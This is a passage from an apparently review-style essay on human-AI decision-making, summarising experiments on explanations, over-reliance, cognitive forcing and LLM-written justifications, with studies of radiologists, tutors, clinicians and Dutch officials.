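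They compare two displays that both highlight text. In the first, a system is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so a reader can confirm the answer in seconds. In the second, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentence in which the reviewer was "wowed" by the special effects. The highlight is accurate and looks convincing, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader can discover that only by reading the review, which means doing the whole task themselves.

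Explanations that help people check a model's answer suit problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. Such explanations can make even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels 80% of images correctly alone and an AI that labels 10% correctly. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and label the rest themselves, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

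A list of influential features rarely allows such a check. The features can seem sensible when the prediction is wrong, as with the film review, or poor when it is right, so a person who notices poor features still has to solve the problem. Occasionally the list exposes a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. If the outcome lies in the future, no display of features can confirm the prediction, which would explain why explanations did so little for people predicting whether defendants would be arrested again.

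Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow people to check the answer. People and AI achieved synergy in only 3 of these 24, and in those 3 they also achieved it without the explanation. In the other 5, the explanation did allow checking, and people and AI achieved synergy in all of them. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were out. The 5 successes also involved tasks, including trivia questions and mazes, that differed from those in most of the failures, so the task may account for part of the difference.

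### Mazes, effort and rewards

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied how much effort it took to check a prediction. They suppose that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain from getting the answer right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many people will skip both and accept the prediction. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

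In five studies with 731 online workers, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The first study used mazes of three sizes. In the small (10 × 10 squares) and medium (25 × 25) mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted path as without it. In the large mazes (50 × 50), the path reduced over-reliance and, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, also made people more accurate. The second study replaced the path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which contained the same information but took more work to follow. People who read the directions over-relied more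 than people who saw the path, and did no better than people with no explanation.

In a third study, part of the path turned blue after it went through a wall. The group had only 15 people, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer when its error is obvious, but others couldn't usefully copy the design, because a program that can detect where its path crosses a wall could reject the answer itself.

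In the fourth study, 114 participants worked on large mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher, and the highlighted path again reduced over-reliance. In the fifth study, 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for less. They would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and in medium mazes, about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The explanations they valued more were therefore roughly the ones that reduced their errors.

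These results count against the view that people can't help accepting wrong predictions. They also fit the theory that an explanation adds nothing for a rational person who has already seen the whole case. The maze contains everything needed to find the exit, so showing the path adds no new information, but it saves a real person a long search.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Judging a beer review may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and reading an LSAT argument may have been about as hard as answering the question. This is plausible, but nobody measured effort in those experiments.

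Mazes are close to the best possible case for explanations because each path showed exactly whether the suggestion was right. A heatmap over an X-ray does not show whether the patient has the disease. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations and low stakes, and that their findings may not carry over to uncertain outcomes. Even the higher reward was only 50 cents. A doctor has far more reason to be careful, but may have much less time per case.

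More recent work on fact-checking also suggests that people value material they can check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 208 people. Participants most often named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw a written explanation from a language model.

### Making people think before the answer appears

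If an explanation can't be made easy to check, a designer can instead try to make people put in more effort. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision to make the person think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. It also suggested replacements and gave figures for carbohydrates and flavour as the explanation.

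Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Three forcing designs delayed them. In one, participants had to click to see the suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds. The researchers compared the three forcing designs as a group with the ordinary designs, then found no significant differences among the three. The results below are for participants' choices of which ingredient to remove.

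| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | n/a | 64% | 48% |

In cases where the AI was wrong, people without its advice chose the right ingredient about half the time, compared with 8% of the time for people who used an ordinary design. Forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss.

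But forcing did not make people more accurate overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% with the ordinary designs to 67% with forcing, which cancelled most of the gain on the AI's mistakes. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing an AI's output also resisted good advice as well as bad. Forcing is therefore most attractive when accepting a wrong prediction does much more damage than rejecting a right one. When participants also had to choose the best replacement, forcing reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

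Every group that had the AI in this experiment also saw explanations, so the results can't show whether forcing made people use the explanations better or just made them think about the meal.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. For the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups gained by similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points. The evidence that forcing helps people more if they enjoy effortful thinking is therefore mixed.

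Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). With the forcing designs, they also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues based their claim of a trade-off partly on correlations showing that people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. That could simply mean that trusting people accept more suggestions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes users as finding the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome, which is a stronger claim than these ratings support.

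Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition. The paper also describes an experiment in which participants who saw only part of the AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better. This fits the maze results, since a complete solution is easier to check than a partial one.

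*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that forcing has a more basic limitation, because the explanation still covers only the option the machine recommends. Someone who rejects that option gets no help with the others. The paper proposes giving people evidence for and against several options and letting them decide. Bansal and colleagues had tried a modest version of this by explaining the second most likely answer as well as the predicted one, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. They still told participants which answer the model predicted, so their result does not show what would happen if people saw the evidence without a recommendation.

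## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A heatmap or a list of influential features is calculated from the model that made the prediction. It may be a crude summary, but anyone with the model can repeat the calculation. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing likely words one after another. This process doesn't ensure that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer. The text is usually fluent whether the answer is right or wrong, so fluency is weak evidence that the answer is right.

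A designer can also change how persuasive an explanation is without changing the prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, predict whether school students would pass a class and explain each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o made the same prediction with all three styles for 55 of 58 students.

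Language models can generate justifications even for plainly wrong answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly taken from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had told a language model to invent plausible errors, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. One group checked each fact against the full article, another checked it against the three paragraphs that best matched it, and a third saw an explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the fact.

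People who read the explanations caught fewer errors. Those who saw the three paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as those who saw the full article, and did so faster. The model was told to justify every answer. That instruction made the experiment a harsher test than many real uses, and a model told to look for mistakes might have helped. The model sometimes wrote that a wrong fact was wrong despite the instruction, and the researchers kept those explanations, which should have made errors easier to catch.

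### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with several other kinds of help. Their participants were university students in science and technology, who earned 10 shekels for each right answer. In the first study, 27 students worked out the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered before seeing the prediction, after seeing it, and again after seeing the explanation. In one block of puzzles the explanation was a heatmap, and in the other it was a few lines written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

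| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction made the students more accurate. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. But these averages combine heatmaps with written explanations, and a study of 27 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle again.

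The other two studies gave each group of 20 students one kind of help from the start. In one, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles. In the other, 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions, with predictions from ChatGPT-5. In both studies, the researchers chose items so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| What students saw | Puzzles: right answers | LSAT: right answers | LSAT: right predictions accepted | LSAT: error recovery |
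|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 24.6% | Not tested | n/a | n/a |
| Prediction only | 53.5% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 55.0% | Not tested | n/a | n/a |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and probability of each answer | 60.5% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

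On the puzzles, all the groups with a prediction did far better than the students who worked alone, but the differences among the kinds of help were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion in *The Persuasion Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, where they wrote that written explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. Students who read the explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities.

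With 20 students and four wrong predictions each, those percentages correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The overall test in the earlier version also included the students who worked alone and a simulated policy that combined students' answers with the AI's, so it could give a significant result even if the kinds of help were equally good. The groups also saw predictions from different models. The researchers selected puzzles for each group separately to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

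The simulated policy accepted the AI's answer when its probability was more than 10 percentage points higher than the next most likely answer's, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The policy scored 69.5% when applied to the answers of students who had seen the same probabilities, compared with the 60.5% those students scored. The probabilities therefore held useful information about when to follow the AI that the students had not fully used.

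The LSAT result is more favourable to written explanations. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised both the rate at which students accepted right predictions and the rate at which they recovered from wrong ones by at least 20 percentage points. If the explanations had only persuaded students to follow the AI more often, the second rate would have fallen. The students also beat the AI's 60%, but the study cannot establish synergy because no group worked without the AI.

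Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, whereas readers have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The researchers also gave the language models different instructions. They asked for the logic behind the best choice in the puzzles, but for the LSAT they asked for a sentence or two on each of the four answers, summarizing it and explaining how it related to the argument. Students who doubted the prediction therefore had help with the other answers. The summaries may also have helped some students understand the questions, since the researchers required good English but did not test it.

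Bansal and colleagues had explained the two most likely answers to LSAT questions and found no clear gain, so covering several options may not be enough. The two studies by Cohen and colleagues differ in task, model and explanation, so they cannot separate the effects of each. The LSAT finding is also based on groups of 20 students and four wrong predictions. It needs repeating with more questions before anyone treats it as a general property of written explanations.

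### Neutral and persuasive styles

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people in old census records earned more than a certain income. Participants saw the facts of each case in a table with GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in one of the three styles. Each participant made 20 judgements and learned the right answer after each one.

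None of the styles made a reliable difference to accuracy. Reliance rose most with the neutral explanations, the only style that produced a statistically significant increase over the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. People who read them also took longer to decide, even though the researchers started timing only after the full text had appeared.

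An ordinary, neutral explanation was enough to make people follow the AI more often, so a designer can't prevent undue influence just by telling a model to avoid aggressive persuasion. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve.

As with predictions of re-arrest, the explanations gave people no way to check the answer, so they could only judge whether the argument sounded plausible.

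### Explanations alongside the evidence

In fact-checking, readers can also compare an explanation with its sources. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 participants each considered eight claims, and the AI was right about half of them. Participants could use the AI's verdict or decide that a claim needed more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two documents it had based its verdict on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

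| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations changed how much people read, but did not significantly change how often they used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. Many participants seem to have treated the explanation as a summary, which saved effort without measurably worsening their decisions. Some said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot the AI's mistakes.

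Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped. The researchers also counted participants who wanted more research as not using the AI, even if those participants thought the verdict was probably right. People can also find evidence persuasive for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

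In a pilot, Warren and colleagues had asked people whether each claim was true. Several participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. When the evidence is short and readily available, people may not need a prediction or an explanation of it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They all saw photographs and specifications of each car, along with predictions from GPT-5.1 that were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written explanations.

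The explanations raised the share of correct predictions that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong predictions that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People became about 3 percentage points more accurate overall, mainly because they followed a fairly accurate AI more often. They would still have done better by copying it, and even the most accurate of the experiment's four groups scored 66.9%.

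Mishra and colleagues argue that an explanation of how a system reached its prediction is not further evidence about the car, and they connect this to Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

The same experiment showed more clearly that an explanation can persuade people without giving them information about whether the AI is right. Some participants also saw separate predictions based on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers had selected cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two predictions agreed. When the two predictions agreed, showing them raised participants' acceptance of the AI's correct predictions from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered their rejection of its wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

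Participants may have treated the agreement as independent confirmation, even though all the predictions came from the same model, which could make the same mistake with the photographs as with the specifications. Amin and colleagues describe a similar kind of double-counting, but here people may be counting the AI's evidence twice.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

People often ask a chatbot a question and read whatever it writes, without separating the answer from the explanation. Two large sets of experiments compare people who have this kind of help with people who do not. Neither set varies the explanation alone, so the results reflect the influence of both the answer and its wording.

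In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let people decline to answer. They chose details that Step 3.5 Flash, a language model made by StepFun, almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

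| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional AI, confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Optional AI, reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI's answer always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

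Without money at stake, the share of right answers across these three experiments fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to some they would have answered with "I don't know". In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

Putting money at stake made people with access to the AI consult it less and answer more accurately, but having access still hurt their results. At the average rates in the experiment with reminders, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with access to the AI and about 3 cents without it.

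Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know this. With equal gains and losses, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and someone used to accurate chatbots could reasonably expect the AI to be right more than half the time. Collins's objection to the experiment with reversed predictions applies here too.

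The results show that when a model gives an answer instead of "I don't know", people can lose a useful warning and may not doubt the answer themselves. How often this happens depends on the model. The newer models tested, including GPT-5.5, often answered the other questions correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest one. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

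Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people could check for themselves. The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the first of three main experiments, 359 people came to a laboratory, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale.

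People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it for only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

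The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some participants would have made the same mistakes without it. Its wrong answers were the ones that most tempt people working alone, and Shaw and Nave did not record participants' initial judgements. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it compares people with and without access to the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They count every wrong AI answer that a person followed as surrender. As with automation bias, justifying that label requires a record of how people checked the answers, which the experiments lack. More intelligent participants followed fewer wrong answers, which could be because they scrutinized the answers more or because they were better able to find the errors.

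People were more selective about following the chatbot when they were paid for right answers and told after each puzzle whether they had been correct. In another experiment, about half of the 450 people who used the chatbot worked under these conditions. They overrode 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Feedback on a puzzle is much easier to learn from than feedback on the risk estimates in Green and Chen's experiments, because a puzzle has a definite answer.

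Wrong answers from the chatbot still made people less accurate. With rewards and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was set to be wrong. Without rewards and feedback, they solved 42.4% and 30.7%. The extra effort improved people's own reasoning at least as much as it protected them from the chatbot's errors. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and feedback together, so it's unclear from the experiment which mattered more.

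### When a written explanation helps

A written explanation helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones when they can check it against the case. People could check the LSAT explanations, which related each possible answer to an argument they could read. They can't do the same with an explanation of a car's price or a student's likely grade, or with a justification that leaves out the passage that would contradict it. In such cases, a sound explanation and a misleading one can look equally good, and people are likely to follow either.

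In the reasoning puzzles, people accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers even though they could check them, partly because they were inclined to make the same mistake themselves. An explanation is most useful when it gives readers a reason for doubt that they would otherwise miss. A model that has made the error is unlikely to provide that reason if someone asks it only to defend its answer.

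The safer choice for designers is to show the relevant source passage first and, if none exists, to ask the model for the case for and against each plausible answer. The evidence for source passages is stronger because Irons and colleagues compared them directly with written justifications. To test whether covering every plausible answer helps, researchers could give people the same questions and predictions and vary only whether the explanation defends one answer or examines them all.

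## Experiments with doctors, officials and other professionals

Most of the experiments so far have studied online workers and students. Professionals might use predictions better, because they know the work, they often have information that the algorithm lacks, and their mistakes have consequences. But they may be too sure of themselves, like the national security professionals who dismissed the advice in Logg and colleagues' forecasting task.

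### Radiologists and an AI that outperforms most of them

The most detailed evidence comes from chest X-rays. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists assessed past patients from Stanford University's hospital, giving the probability of each abnormality and saying whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

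The radiologists always saw the patient's X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, which were based only on the X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. Each radiologist worked in all four conditions. Most saw each patient once, but 33 judged the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

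Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists judged every case. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with these specialists. The main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in several other ways.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but they became no more accurate on average and took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A statistical combination of their unaided judgements and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

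The average effect combined gains and losses. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them do worse when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, while those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent did worse.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

A rational person never expects to do worse with more information, so the harm shows that the radiologists combined the evidence badly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared judgements of the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted this equation, in which log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the abnormality is present:

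log-odds with the AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without the AI

A rational person would give both weights a value of 1 and count only what the AI's evidence added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of that weight. In the best-fitting version of the model, they also double-counted, as in Amin and colleagues' theory, by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray.

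Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's prediction multiplies the base-rate odds by 6. If that prediction is based only on a shadow she has already considered, she should stay at 20%. With the fitted weights, she moves to 32%. If she gave the AI's evidence full weight but still counted the shadow twice, she would reach 64%.

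As in Kong and colleagues' model, her low weight on the AI limits the damage from counting the shadow twice.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself, because a person who does only that still moves in the right direction, but double-counting can push someone the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimates to sort the judgements by the expected effect of double-counting, then checked how the radiologists' error, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, had changed.

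| Expected effect of the AI on someone who double-counts | Share of judgements | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel, which is why the AI appeared to do nothing on average.

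The researchers had not registered this model in advance, and the weights varied between radiologists. But before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. This makes a lack of information about the AI, which Hullman and colleagues object to in many experiments, a less likely explanation here.

### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

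If showing a prediction often makes a radiologist's assessments worse, a hospital could use the prediction to decide who reads the case. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. For each level of the AI's prediction, the policy could assign the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who saw the prediction.

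When a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. When it costs much more, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, in most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. The two should rarely work together, because when the AI was confident it did better alone than a radiologist using it, and its uncertain predictions made the radiologist worse. If the radiologist were perfectly rational, many more cases would go to the radiologist and AI together.

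The policy assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. They may read cases differently if they know that they receive only the unclear ones, and training might teach them to distinguish the new information in the AI's prediction from what they have already seen. The AI also dates from 2019. A more accurate one would probably take over more cases, but it is not known whether radiologists would use it any better.

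### Whether experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

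| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct category about twice as often as the others, but they still gave the wrong one more than half the time. That group included only five people. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the table can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

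In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who gained from it. They cite a later analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. The two findings on experience are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues measured resistance to wrong suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues measured the total effect of good and bad predictions. An experienced doctor who resists good predictions as well as bad ones may gain no more from the AI than a novice who accepts both.

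Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, observed something similar among tutors. After reading the same guidelines, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In each set of 20 cases, GPT-4's verdict was right in 16.

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
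| Wrong answers where the AI erred, without seeing its verdict | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers where the AI erred, after seeing its verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The wrong verdicts misled tutors less than they misled lay people. But when the verdict was right, going by these figures, tutors answered correctly only about 79% of the time, compared with 87% for lay people. Because the AI was right in most cases, the tutors lost more correct answers by resisting it than they gained. Averaged over all the conditions, lay people were significantly more accurate, but both groups would have done better by copying the AI.

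Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than lay people, so the experiment tested professionals whose training gave them no advantage at the task. Someone who judged an identifiable group of cases better than the AI did would have more to gain from overriding it.

### Biased models, heatmaps and planted errors

An experienced doctor might be able to use an explanation that a layperson could not. A doctor who knows what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray could notice that a heatmap has highlighted the wrong part of the chest and reject the algorithm's diagnosis.

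In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 US clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases they saw predictions from a standard model, and in others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions, which in the biased cases could highlight features irrelevant to the disease.

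| | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy far more than standard predictions raised it, and heatmaps did not reliably limit that harm. With a biased model, the confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect ran from about 3 percentage points worse to 7 better, so a modest benefit is possible. But the heatmaps, which highlighted the areas the model had relied on, did not generally keep clinicians from being misled.

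Heatmaps also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The surgeons saw the three versions in sequence, so even this small rise could come from looking at the scan again.

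In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors and lay people followed GPT-4's wrong verdicts more often when it explained them in writing. Tutors' error rate when GPT-4 was wrong rose from 66% to 75%. Highlighting the relevant phrases had no such effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and both took longer to read than the verdict.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model's wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for one group and in none for the other.

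The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the second group lost about 28 points on each case with a planted error. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including its limitations, but this did not prevent the harm. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm. It also had no group working without the language model, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none.

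### Advice that fits what officials already believe

A caseworker who distrusts algorithms in general may still follow one when its output matches their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence and tested for it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants in the Netherlands considered whether to renew teachers' contracts, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In some versions, the teacher with the unfavourable prediction was from an ethnic minority.

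The first two studies, with 605 and 904 Dutch citizens, did not find that people followed the algorithm more than the human expert. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern.

Civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence than the public, but the timing of the third study may also explain the result. Shortly before it, a scandal broke over the Dutch tax authority, which had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect could fade as the scandal is forgotten. Ibrahim and colleagues gave a similar reason for finding no racial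 gap in influence among online workers.

The comparison with a human expert also limits the first finding. People who show no special deference to algorithms can still accept bad predictions from them, as long as they accept bad predictions equally often from the expert.

In *"Just like I thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations contradicted the officers' professional intuition, and some came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed recommendations more when these agreed with their intuition. The explanations did not affect their trust.

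An officer has reason to be less confident in an algorithm's recommendation when it contradicts her own judgment. Suppose she is right in 70% of yes/no cases, the algorithm is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the algorithm is right 63% of the time, so she should still follow it. If she accepts only the recommendations she agrees with, her decisions are the same as they would have been without the algorithm.

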